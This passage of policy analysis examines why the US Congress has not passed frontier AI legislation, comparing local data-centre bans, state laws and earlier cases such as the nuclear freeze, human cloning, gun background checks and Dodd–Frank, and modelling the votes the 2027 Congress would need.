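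The two issues differ more in who gains and who loses. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that people organise when a policy's costs or benefits fall heavily on a small group. A data centre's neighbours live with the noise and worry about their water and electricity bills, while the people who use its AI services are spread across the country, so the neighbours have a strong reason to attend a meeting. A rule on frontier models would instead cost a few companies a lot and slightly reduce a risk that everyone shares, so the companies organise and most of the public doesn't. Wilson thought laws of this kind usually need a scandal or crisis and a determined politician to promote them.

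Opponents of a data centre also need far fewer allies. In Monterey Park, 5,842 votes would have been enough to win. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on a few committees in Congress, but E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* notes that lobbying hundreds of local governments at once is complex.

Existing law also helps opponents of data centres, because local governments already control land use. In many places a data centre was a "by-right" use, so officials had to approve any project that met the standard rules. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* describes how counties now require a special permit instead, which can require noise studies and public hearings, while some towns have removed data centres from the list of permitted uses altogether. Once a project needs a special permit, it can't go ahead if officials do nothing, so the bias towards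 the status quo that blocks most federal proposals helps people who oppose a data centre. By contrast, no American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model domestically.

A ban on large data centres is easy to write and monitor. Officials can define "large" by the megawatts a data centre uses. They don't have to define a dangerous capability, hire people who can test for it, or worry much about China. But a town council that doesn't have to think about China can also refuse a data centre without considering the harm this does to everyone else.

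### Whether the limits slow AI or move it

A local ban doesn't restrict capability if developers can build the same computing power elsewhere, and often they can. CoStar reports that some developers are moving to existing industrial buildings or to places that welcome them, though others are giving up on contested projects. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may choose neighbouring states with weaker protections, and Brookings expects that moratoria won't slow projects already under way.

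The scale of the cancellations suggests a modest national effect so far. Nobody has measured how much cancelled construction moves elsewhere, but if, for illustration, developers rebuilt two thirds of the $260 billion in cancelled projects in other places, the remaining loss would be about $87 billion. The largest technology companies expected to invest more than $800 billion in data centres and AI in 2026, so the loss would equal about 11 percent of one year's investment. The real share is probably smaller, because the cost of a large project is spread over several years.

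Moving also takes time and money, and developers would have fewer places to go if more states paused construction. A pause in every state that suits large data centres would slow the growth of computing power, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would. Even then, developers could train powerful models at sites below the thresholds. A cluster of ten thousand chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months, would need very roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. Such a site could train a model large enough to fall under SB 53, but it would be too small to fall under New York's moratorium or even the stricter bill. The newest frontier models need much more computing power, so the limits would affect them more, unless developers linked several small sites.

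Limits on data centres are also indiscriminate. Companies use the same buildings to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, so a shortage would raise the price of everyday AI services without making any particular model safer. The limits restrict construction, and if enough places adopted them, they might slow gains in AI capability as a side effect.

### What the comparison says about Congress

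Illinois is the best evidence that the way Congress works explains part of the gap. Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, reports that the state House, including its Republicans, voted unanimously for SB 315, which mandates audits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require similar audits and has sponsors from both parties, but it never reached the U.S. House floor. However, Illinois Republicans were in the minority and had little to gain from opposing a popular bill they couldn't stop.

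California and New York have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, and they still ended up without a limit on releases, so the rule can't explain why Congress has passed nothing stronger. Without the filibuster, mandatory testing would have a better chance, but a president could still reject a licensing law for the same reasons the two governors rejected weaker limits.

Abbott's reversal suggests that how much voters care about an issue also matters. Abbott, a Republican who had courted the AI industry, turned against its construction projects within a year, when voters were angry and he could act without waiting for the legislature. Apart from export controls, the president has no comparable permit to withhold from frontier models.

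The comparison between these states and Washington is weakest on party control, which could explain the difference as well as institutions could. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states that passed frontier laws, while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. The three laws are also not independent cases, because New York amended its law to resemble California's and Illinois copied from both. Most other states have no such law, although nothing in the polls suggests that their voters want one less. States may also have acted partly because Congress had not.

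The November elections created a better test of whether party control affects state AI laws. Bonatesta reports that Democrats took at least 10 legislative chambers from Republicans, including both in Arizona and one each in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. If several of these states pass frontier AI laws in 2027, party control will look like an important cause, because their voters and industries will be largely the same as before. Its effect would still be hard to separate from that of the shift in public mood that helped Democrats win.

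## Earlier issues on which the public wanted limits

Public demand for limits on nuclear weapons, human cloning, gun sales and banking has in each case been roughly as broad as the demand for AI regulation. Congress passed a comprehensive law only on banking. It passed a narrow law on guns after almost a decade of trying, and no binding law on cloning or a nuclear freeze. Since most people wanted limits in all four cases, the size of the majority can't explain why the results differed so much.

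### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980, the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for an American moratorium, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop as well.

In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner reports that support for a nuclear freeze averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent in five polls from 1983, almost the same as the year before. Some supporters knew little about the campaign. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 60 percent favoured a freeze in a Newsweek poll of March 1982, but 43 percent had not heard of the movement behind it.

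Public interest in a nuclear freeze grew quickly in 1982. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for one. On 12 June, close to a million people rallied for a freeze in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Those ten states, together with some cities and counties that also voted, held about a third of the national electorate. In California, President Reagan's home state, the freeze passed by only 52 to 48 percent. News coverage fell rapidly after 1983, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict.

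The Reagan administration campaigned hard against the freeze, sending officials around the country to speak. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing it. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield. Some of his allies had already argued that such a shield would undercut the freeze by offering people who feared nuclear war a different remedy.

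Congress considered the nuclear freeze mainly as a nonbinding resolution. The House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in 1982 and then approved a weaker text by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a clause that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The Republican-majority Senate rejected the resolution in November.

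A week after the House vote, Congress authorised money for the new MX missile. Members could tell voters that they supported a freeze and still fund the weapons it would have stopped. In December 1982, however, Congress had held up money for the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme. The delay suggests that the movement had some influence on spending, at least for a few months.

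Historians disagree about whether the movement changed Reagan's policy. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the two governments agreed to large cuts, and Gorbachev credited antiwar groups with influencing his thinking.

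Maar, who studied White House memos, agrees that the nuclear freeze movement mattered. In one memo, an aide argued that the administration had to adopt the language of a freeze to win over some of the movement's supporters. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, is more sceptical. Reagan had favoured abolishing atomic weapons since 1945, and his arms buildup continued despite the protests. Peterson argues that Reagan treated the movement as a threat to his electoral coalition, and that the movement had lost its strength before his second term, when the agreements came.

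The memos and the timing are good evidence that the movement changed Reagan's rhetoric. Its effect on his actions is less certain, because the treaties also depended on Gorbachev and on a Soviet economy that could hardly afford the arms race. Either way, the public got arms reductions years later, by a route Congress had not chosen.

### Human reproductive cloning

In 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Americans overwhelmingly opposed cloning people, and about nine in ten called it morally wrong in Gallup polls of the early 2000s. Attention rose briefly after the Dolly announcement and again in December 2002, when the company Clonaid said that a cloned baby had been born, though it never released test results to prove this.

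President Clinton quickly barred federal funding for human cloning. Private laboratories could still try it, so the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* calls the order largely symbolic.

Congress could not agree on a law on human cloning because Republican leaders backed bills to ban both reproductive and research cloning, while Democratic leaders backed bills to ban only reproductive cloning. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a womb so that it could become a child. In research cloning, scientists would take stem cells from a cloned embryo, which destroys it, in the hope of developing treatments.

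In July 2001, the House rejected an amendment to allow research cloning by 249 votes to 178, then passed a complete ban by 265 to 162. President George W. Bush was ready to sign it, but the Senate never voted on it. In February 2003, the House passed another ban by 241 to 155, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and $1 million per violation, according to Agres in *House passes anti-cloning measure*. That bill also died in the Senate. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, had introduced a rival bill to ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning under ethical rules.

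The Center for Public Integrity reported widespread agreement in Congress that reproductive cloning should be illegal. Disagreement over research cloning could still keep it legal. Suppose that 55 of 100 senators want to ban all cloning and 45 want to ban only reproductive cloning. If each group would rather have no law than the other group's law, neither bill can get 60 votes, even though all 100 senators oppose cloning people. Opponents of research cloning had a reason to prefer no law to a narrow ban, which would have implied that creating and destroying embryos was acceptable.

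AI rules could fail in the same way. Many members of both parties accept outside audits of frontier developers, but they disagree about whether a federal law should preempt state laws. If enough Republicans would rather have no law than one without preemption, and enough Democrats would rather have no law than one with it, Congress won't require audits. Agreement should be easier than it was on cloning, though, because negotiators can limit preemption to a few subjects or a few years. People who thought destroying an embryo was killing had little room to compromise.

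The lack of a law against human cloning has also done little visible harm, because nobody has shown that they cloned a baby. Few people had much to gain from trying. AI companies, by contrast, are spending heavily to build the systems that many voters want to limit.

### Background checks for gun buyers

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to check whether a buyer has a disqualifying record, such as a felony conviction, but it generally exempts private sellers. For more than two decades, 80 to 90 percent of Americans have supported extending the checks to private sales, according to The Trace (2022).

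The best chance to pass such a law came after December 2012, when a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama campaigned for new gun laws, and Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, had a proposal ready. In April 2013, a majority of 54 senators voted for it, but it failed because ending debate required 60 votes.

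The 60-vote rule explains the defeat, but not why so few Republicans voted for a measure that most of their voters told pollsters they supported. One reason is that those voters were much less supportive of gun control in general. Local News Matters (2022) reports that in 2020 only 24 percent of people who voted for a Republican House candidate wanted to make it harder to buy a gun. Opponents of gun control may also care more about the issue than supporters do. In a CNN poll of February 2022, 45 percent of Republican-leaning voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, compared with 40 percent of Democratic-leaning voters.

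Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas. A bipartisan group of 20 senators spent a month negotiating the bill, which passed the Senate 65 to 33 and the House 234 to 193. The Rockefeller Institute's *Understanding the New Gun Policy Collision* calls it the first significant new federal gun law in nearly thirty years. The law added checks of juvenile records for buyers under 21 and funded state programmes to take guns from dangerous people, but it did not extend background checks to all private sales.

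Fifteen Republican senators voted for the bill. McDermott and Jones (2022) think support among Republican voters probably helped persuade them, but say the law fell far short of what large majorities wanted. Still, Pew Research Center (2022) found in July that 64 percent of the public approved of the law and 21 percent disapproved. A weak law can therefore be popular even when most people would have supported a stronger one.

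### Why polls overstated support at the ballot box

Referendum results also cast doubt on whether nine in ten Americans firmly wanted background checks. Nate Cohn of The New York Times compared national polls with referendums on background checks for guns or ammunition in four Democratic-leaning states. In Washington State, 59 percent voted in favour, 22 points fewer than the polls implied. In Nevada, 50 percent did, 36 points fewer than implied. In Maine, the measure lost with 48 percent. The results closely followed each state's vote in the 2016 presidential election.

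Critics objected that Cohn had compared national polls with state votes, and that the measures had won in three of the four states. But the political analyst Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw found the same gap between support and votes when they estimated opinion within each state. They estimated support in Nevada at 86 percent, but the measure got 50.4 percent of the vote.

Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that he and his colleagues had matched about 200 ballot measures with estimates of state opinion. Votes and polled support were clearly related, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. But the more popular a proposal was in polls, the further its vote tended to fall short of them. This happened to conservative proposals, such as requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, and liberal ones, such as raising the minimum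 wage.

One explanation for the gap between issue polls and ballot results is status-quo bias. A typical poll question asks whether people like a policy, while a ballot measure asks them to change the law. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) tested this explanation by asking people about policies such as background checks and legal marijuana in one of three ways: with ordinary poll wording, with wording that stressed that the policy would change current law, or with the language of a ballot measure. Mentioning the change usually lowered support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour, but this effect explained only part of the gap.

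Campaigns probably explain some of the rest. In two survey experiments, *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) found that arguments against a measure had more effect than arguments for it. A voter who likes background checks may hesitate on hearing that a father would need one to sell a gun to his son. Voters may also learn their party's position during the campaign, which would explain why the gun results looked so much like the presidential vote.

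If a referendum on AI safety standards fell as far short of its polling as referendums on background checks did, the 86 percent support in Quinnipiac's September poll would become 50 to 64 percent. That would still be enough to win, but not enough to make senators afraid to oppose the standards. The drop might be smaller, because Quinnipiac's question already included a drawback, slower AI development, while most poll questions about background checks include none.

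The local votes against data centres are weak evidence that AI rules would do better, because blocking a data centre preserves the status quo, while licensing frontier models would change it.

### Bank regulation after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis affected far more people than the other three issues. Millions lost jobs or homes while the government rescued large banks with public money. In early 2009, more than eight in ten Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. Support for regulation was broad but not exceptional. In an April 2010 Washington Post–ABC News poll, about two thirds wanted stricter rules for banks.

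The Obama administration published a detailed plan in 2009, and the House passed a bill that December. In April 2010, Republicans were blocking debate in the Senate when a committee questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs about how it had made money during the crisis. Culpepper, Jung and Lee argue in *Banklash* that the resulting media storm led Republicans to end their filibuster. They did so a day after the hearing, which fits this account, although they had also been negotiating over the bill. The Senate gave final approval to the Dodd–Frank Act in July by 60 votes to 39, with three Republicans in favour.

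Culpepper and his colleagues also tested whether news of a scandal makes people want more regulation. In 2020, they gave people in six countries a mock news article based on real coverage. Some Americans read that Wells Fargo had mistreated its customers, while others read an unremarkable story about the retailer Office Depot. Everyone gave their opinion of six statements, for example that bankers who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5.

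All five versions of the scandal story raised support for regulation across the six countries, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who read about a scandal wanted more regulation than about 56 percent of those who read the ordinary story. The effect is small, but it came from a single article, and people hear about a major scandal for weeks.

The American evidence is mixed. The Wells Fargo stories raised support for regulation, but a follow-up story about Goldman Sachs a few months later had no significant effect in the United States. Culpepper and colleagues attribute this to the heated election campaign of September 2020. If they are right, an AI scandal might move American opinion less during a campaign than at a quieter time.

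An AI scandal might influence politicians more than the public, since most people already want more AI regulation. According to a summary of the same research project by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, financial scandals also "remind politicians of what the public wants". Such a reminder could be useful on AI if lawmakers underestimate public support for rules, as they do on other issues.

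Dodd–Frank left federal agencies to write almost 400 rules, and public attention had moved on by the time they wrote many of them. Five years after the law passed, more than a third were unfinished, according to the law firm Davis Polk. One of the rules, the Volcker rule, limits banks' trading for their own profit. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found that about 93 percent of the agencies' meetings with outsiders during early work on it were with financial companies, their trade groups or their lawyers. Culpepper had earlier described this kind of policymaking as quiet politics. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

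The law still had a considerable effect. Agencies eventually wrote most of the rules, and the country got its first regulator devoted to consumer finance. Banks were better at delaying and softening the law than at undoing it.

### Which features AI shares with each case

| | Nuclear freeze | Human cloning | Background checks | Bank regulation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
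| Public support | 72% | About 90% thought cloning people wrong | 80–90% | About two thirds | 86% for safety standards, about 30% for a halt |
| Salience | High in 1982–83, then fell | Short bursts | High after shootings | Very high | Rising, but rarely voters' main issue |
| Organised opposition | The White House and its allies | To each version of the ban | Gun-rights groups | Banks | Part of the AI industry |
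| Partisan division | Mostly among leaders | Over research cloning | Strong | Strong in Congress | Modest among voters |
| Ready bill | A non-binding resolution | Two rival bills | Yes | Yes | Yes, under revision |
| Foreign competition | Soviet Union | Little | None | Minor | China |
| Visible disaster | None | None | Sandy Hook, later Uvalde | The 2008 crisis | Cyberattacks by AI agents, but no catastrophe |
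| Result in Congress | House resolution only | Bans passed the House twice | Failed in 2013, narrow law in 2022 | Broad law, softened later | No law yet |

Proposals to pause AI have most in common with the nuclear freeze. Supporters of each have asked Americans to stop something that a rival might continue, to prevent a disaster that has not happened. In both cases, the president dismissed the campaign as the work of people with hidden motives. The freeze also shows how Congress could respond without changing much, by passing a resolution against superintelligence while still funding AI for the armed forces. The comparison is much weaker for audits or testing, which the United States could require without China's agreement.

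A ban on superintelligence also resembles a ban on human cloning because it would prohibit something nobody has yet made. For the FRONTIER Act, the closer parallel is that a second dispute blocked a cloning rule that both parties wanted.

Like background checks for gun buyers, AI regulation has a bill ready, faces organised opposition and needs 60 votes in the Senate. The main difference is that most Republican voters want stricter AI regulation, whereas few wanted guns to be harder to buy. A Republican senator who votes for an AI bill therefore has less to fear from these voters, unless they start to adopt Trump's position on the issue.

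Bank regulation is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of AI rules. Banking and AI both have a few very large companies and products that many people rely on, and most voters find both subjects hard to understand. But AI has caused nothing comparable to the 2008 crisis. The table also omits that Democrats held the presidency, the House and 59 Senate seats when the Senate took up Dodd–Frank, so the bill's supporters needed very few Republicans.

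### The problem of choosing cases

People who pick historical cases already know how they ended, so they can reach the conclusion they want without misstating any facts. A supporter of AI rules can choose the banks, and an opponent who thinks public demand for them will fade can choose the freeze.

The choice can also make a cause look stronger than it is. Culpepper and his colleagues note that accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led to a new corporate law in 2002, just as the Goldman hearing helped Dodd–Frank pass. Both examples start with a law and trace it back to a scandal. The link is less consistent if we start with scandals. The Wells Fargo scandal, which the researchers used in their experiment, became national news in 2016, but Congress loosened bank regulation less than two years later.

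All four issues were also prominent enough to reach a vote in Congress. The list omits popular proposals that never got a hearing, which makes Congress look more responsive than it is. It also omits limits that Congress adopted with less of a struggle. In 1971, for example, Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building their own. Including the airliner would make foreign competition look like less of an obstacle.

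Four cases, even if chosen more fairly, would be too few to separate the causes. The one comprehensive law followed the most widely felt disaster and passed when one party was unusually strong, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding which cases to include before they look at the results, as Gilens did when he collected poll questions. He found that about half of very popular changes succeeded, which is a better guide to the odds for a popular AI rule than one success out of four. The case histories are more useful for showing how such a rule might fail.

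## What the Congress of 2027 could pass

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but a law on frontier models would still need some Republican votes in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take many more Republican votes in both chambers.

### The seats

Democrats won 260 House seats in November, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Republicans won 173. The other two seats are in Louisiana, which holds runoff elections on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats also secured a 56-44 Senate majority, counting independents such as Bernie Sanders as Democrats (The National, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska to secure 56-44 Senate majority for Democrats*).

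The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 260 | 56 |
| Republicans | 173, with two seats undecided | 44 |
| Votes to pass an ordinary bill | 218 | 60, to end a filibuster |
| Republicans needed | None | 4 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed | 28 to 30 | 11 |

For each Democratic senator who opposes a bill, the bill needs one more Republican vote. In the House, leaders could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes. Michele Swers, a political scientist quoted by Lee, notes that small groups within a party have a lot of influence when its majority is narrow. A House majority this large should make it harder for one faction to hold up an AI bill.

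The same numbers make preemption on Republican terms very unlikely. Before the elections, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* calculated that such a bill would need seven Democratic senators. From January it would need 16, and Democratic leaders would decide whether it got a vote.

### The members who decide

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that what Congress can pass depends on a few members at particular points in the range of opinion. If the 100 senators stood in a line, with those who want the strictest AI law at the front, a bill to tighten the rules would pick up votes from the front backwards. The 60th senator, called the filibuster pivot, would decide whether the bill survived a filibuster. If the president vetoed it, the decision would pass to the veto pivots, who are the 67th senator and the 290th representative in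 a similar line.

If every Democrat is more favourable to a bill than any Republican, the filibuster pivot is the fourth most favourable Republican senator. The veto pivots are the eleventh most favourable Republican senator and roughly the thirtieth most favourable Republican representative.

Krehbiel assumes that each member has a favourite policy and votes for whichever option is closer to it. Let x be a member's favourite point on the scale of restriction and b the bill. If the alternative is no law, at step 0, the member votes for the bill when

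|b − x| < |0 − x|,

which for a bill stricter than x means b < 2x. The next table applies this rule to hypothetical preferences, treating the steps as evenly spaced.

| Who must agree | Favourite policy | Accepts any bill below |
|---|---|---|
| Filibuster pivot | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Veto pivot, House | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Veto pivot, Senate | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| President | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these preferences, a mandatory audit at step 2 would get past a filibuster, but the president would veto it and the override would fail in both chambers. Only a bill below 1.6 could become law over his veto. If the president's favourite policy moved from 0.4 to just above 1, the audit would become law even if no member of Congress changed position.

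The model leaves out party leaders and committee chairs, who can also block bills. It places every bill on a single line, although real AI bills combine duties for developers with rules about state laws.

### Audits, blocking powers and a pause

**Mandatory audits with a federal floor.** A law that required outside audits and let states demand more would need four Republican senators and Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Hawley is the most obvious Republican vote. In September he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

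It is much less clear who the other three would be. Thune's bill with Klobuchar was still far from a deal in early October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That month Maria Cantwell, who is due to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that called for the government and independent experts to oversee frontier models constantly but did not mention preemption. Adam Thierer replied that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell took preemption seriously. Thierer is not in Congress, but the House Republicans who sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July also wanted a uniform national standard in return for audits. Trump asked Congress for broad preemption in March, so he might veto a federal floor even if he didn't object to the audits.

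**Government power to block a model.** Some House Republicans support giving the government an emergency power to block a model. Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee until January, told reporters in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Such a power costs a company nothing until something goes wrong, so a Republican who dislikes licensing could accept it.

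The leading bills now go at least this far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill is the strictest because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

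Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing. He may object less to an emergency power, because his Commerce Secretary would hold it until January 2029. Some Democrats may hesitate for the same reason, since an administration could use the power against a company it disliked.

**A pause.** In December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced model development and data-centre construction (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Sanders also wants a pause. In September he proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-authored the bill.

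Hashim and Irwin call the ban a radical position that is gaining traction, but it would need much more support to pass. If half of the Democratic senators opposed a pause, 32 of the 44 Republicans would have to vote to end debate, and 39 to override a veto. Since Trump and Johnson have both rejected a halt, a pause has almost no chance in this Congress without a serious accident.

### What divides Democrats

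Preemption was the main dispute until November. Many Democrats thought preemption made the original FRONTIER Act unacceptable, and party leaders also resented Trahan for proposing the bill without them. The dispute over preemption has faded among the sponsors of the main bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift brings Democrats closer together, but they still need four Republicans, whose most likely request is preemption.

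In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a broader split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Since the elections, Democrats can pass a strict bill in the House, watch it fail in the Senate and campaign on it in 2028, or accept a weaker law sooner. Trahan argues against waiting in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Members who expect a Democratic president in 2029 have a reason to hold out for a stricter law, though two years is a long delay for a technology that changes this quickly.

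### Who would write the law

Democrats also disagree about which committee should be in charge. Normally the standing committees would write the bills, mainly Commerce in the Senate and Energy and Commerce in the House. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject, to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in November, when Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

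Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint House-Senate committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes his letter to Hickenlooper, in which he proposes that the Senate take up existing bipartisan bills at the same time and give the standing committees a larger role in oversight. Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers, and a ban on AI improving itself in ways that could let it escape human control.

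The plan is part of Van Hollen's campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as the Democrats' Senate leader. Schumer's office says he has worked for months with incoming committee chairs on an agenda for January. In one count, 16 senators publicly supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, three more opposed Schumer, and 31 were undeclared or unclear. The winner needs 29 votes. Both men promise to make AI a priority, so the contest may affect the procedure more than the content of a bill.

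A new committee could save time because AI falls under so many existing ones, but setting it up could cause delays. Republicans can filibuster a Senate resolution that creates a select committee, so Democrats might need four Republican votes to pass it. The chairs of existing committees also rarely give up control of an important subject willingly.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a joint select committee to deal with the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. What the committee could achieve would depend on the powers Congress gave it. In 2011, Congress set up a joint committee to reduce the budget deficit and guaranteed its proposal a quick vote, with no amendments and no filibuster, but its members, half from each party, failed to agree on one. With a similar guarantee, an AI committee's proposal could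 avoid a filibuster, though the president could still veto it.

The veto also limits what Democrats could gain by abolishing the filibuster. Fifty-one senators could abolish it, but a bill that Trump vetoed would still need 67 votes in the Senate.

### Routes around a stalled bill

Congressional leaders could attach AI rules to the annual defence bill. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and could still be vetoed, but opponents would have to block the whole defence bill to stop the AI rules. Some Republicans who would block a separate audit bill might accept audit requirements as part of the defence bill.

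Congress has overridden Trump's veto of a defence bill before. He vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. But he was about to leave office, and Republicans were voting for soldiers' pay and weapons. They might be less willing to support a defence bill that included an AI rule, and could insist on removing the rule first.

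Spending bills offer similar leverage, since the government shuts down if Congress doesn't pass them. Democrats could use them to increase the testing centre's $10 million budget, or to bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. Such conditions usually last only a year, and a spending bill is poorly suited to creating a permanent licensing system.

Hearings need no Republican votes. A committee majority can summon executives and demand documents, and Casar has said that the heads of AI companies should testify under oath. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips, data centres and the industry's links to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hearings can't restrict a model, but they could reveal incidents that companies had not disclosed and keep the subject in the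 news. The Senate can also skip most of its usual procedure and pass a bill at once, but only if no senator objects. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The White House since September

Since calling AI's dangers a hoax on 14 September, Trump has moved towards supervising AI companies but has not accepted that a law is needed. On 29 September he and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. By early December his Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

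Hashim and colleagues go further, saying Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, officials have a say over releases without statutory authority, and companies face something like step 2 or 3 in practice while the law stays at step 0. But Trump could drop the arrangement whenever he liked, or apply it more gently to companies he favoured.

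He still seems to oppose binding rules. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report from 6 November, notes that he has repeatedly dismissed calls for them. Ten days later, in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expected stiff opposition from the administration.

The auditor deadline could still affect votes in Congress. A Republican senator who supported mandatory audits could say that the bill only put into law what Trump had asked for. A senator looking for a reason to vote no could say that companies were hiring auditors anyway.

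### Forecasts

Published forecasts mostly agree that a law is unlikely without Republican help, but they are vague about how unlikely. Before the midterms, LawAI thought bargaining over preemption would most likely produce no law. On 9 October, Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of the Democrats' proposals would pass in 2026, and that none would pass afterwards unless some Republicans broke with their party. Claims Journal considered any legislation unlikely to pass while Trump is president.

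Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, was more optimistic in the same report, saying, "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." He was thinking of a crisis that builds enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and thought Democrats might also use bills that must pass every year. On 7 December Smith wrote that the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

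Share prices are a poor guide to what Congress will pass. Technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the elections, and some investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. But according to Claims Journal, they also doubted whether spending on AI would pay off, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to fear of regulation.

The disagreement between Mills and the pessimists may be mostly about whether a crisis will happen. If F is the chance that both chambers pass a bill, S the chance that the president signs it and O the chance that Congress overrides him if he doesn't, the chance of a law is

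F × [S + (1 − S) × O].

If F is 50 percent, S is 30 percent and O is 10 percent in a quiet year, the chance of a law is about 19 percent. If a serious accident raised F, S and O to 80, 50 and 30 percent, the chance would be 52 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they show how someone could think a law unlikely today and still quite likely after an accident. None of the forecasters gave a number or specified how strong a law would have to be to count, so it will be hard to judge later who was right.

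### What a weak first law would lead to

The most likely law is a weak one, because it has to satisfy the pivotal legislators. Supporters of stricter rules would then have to decide whether to vote for it.

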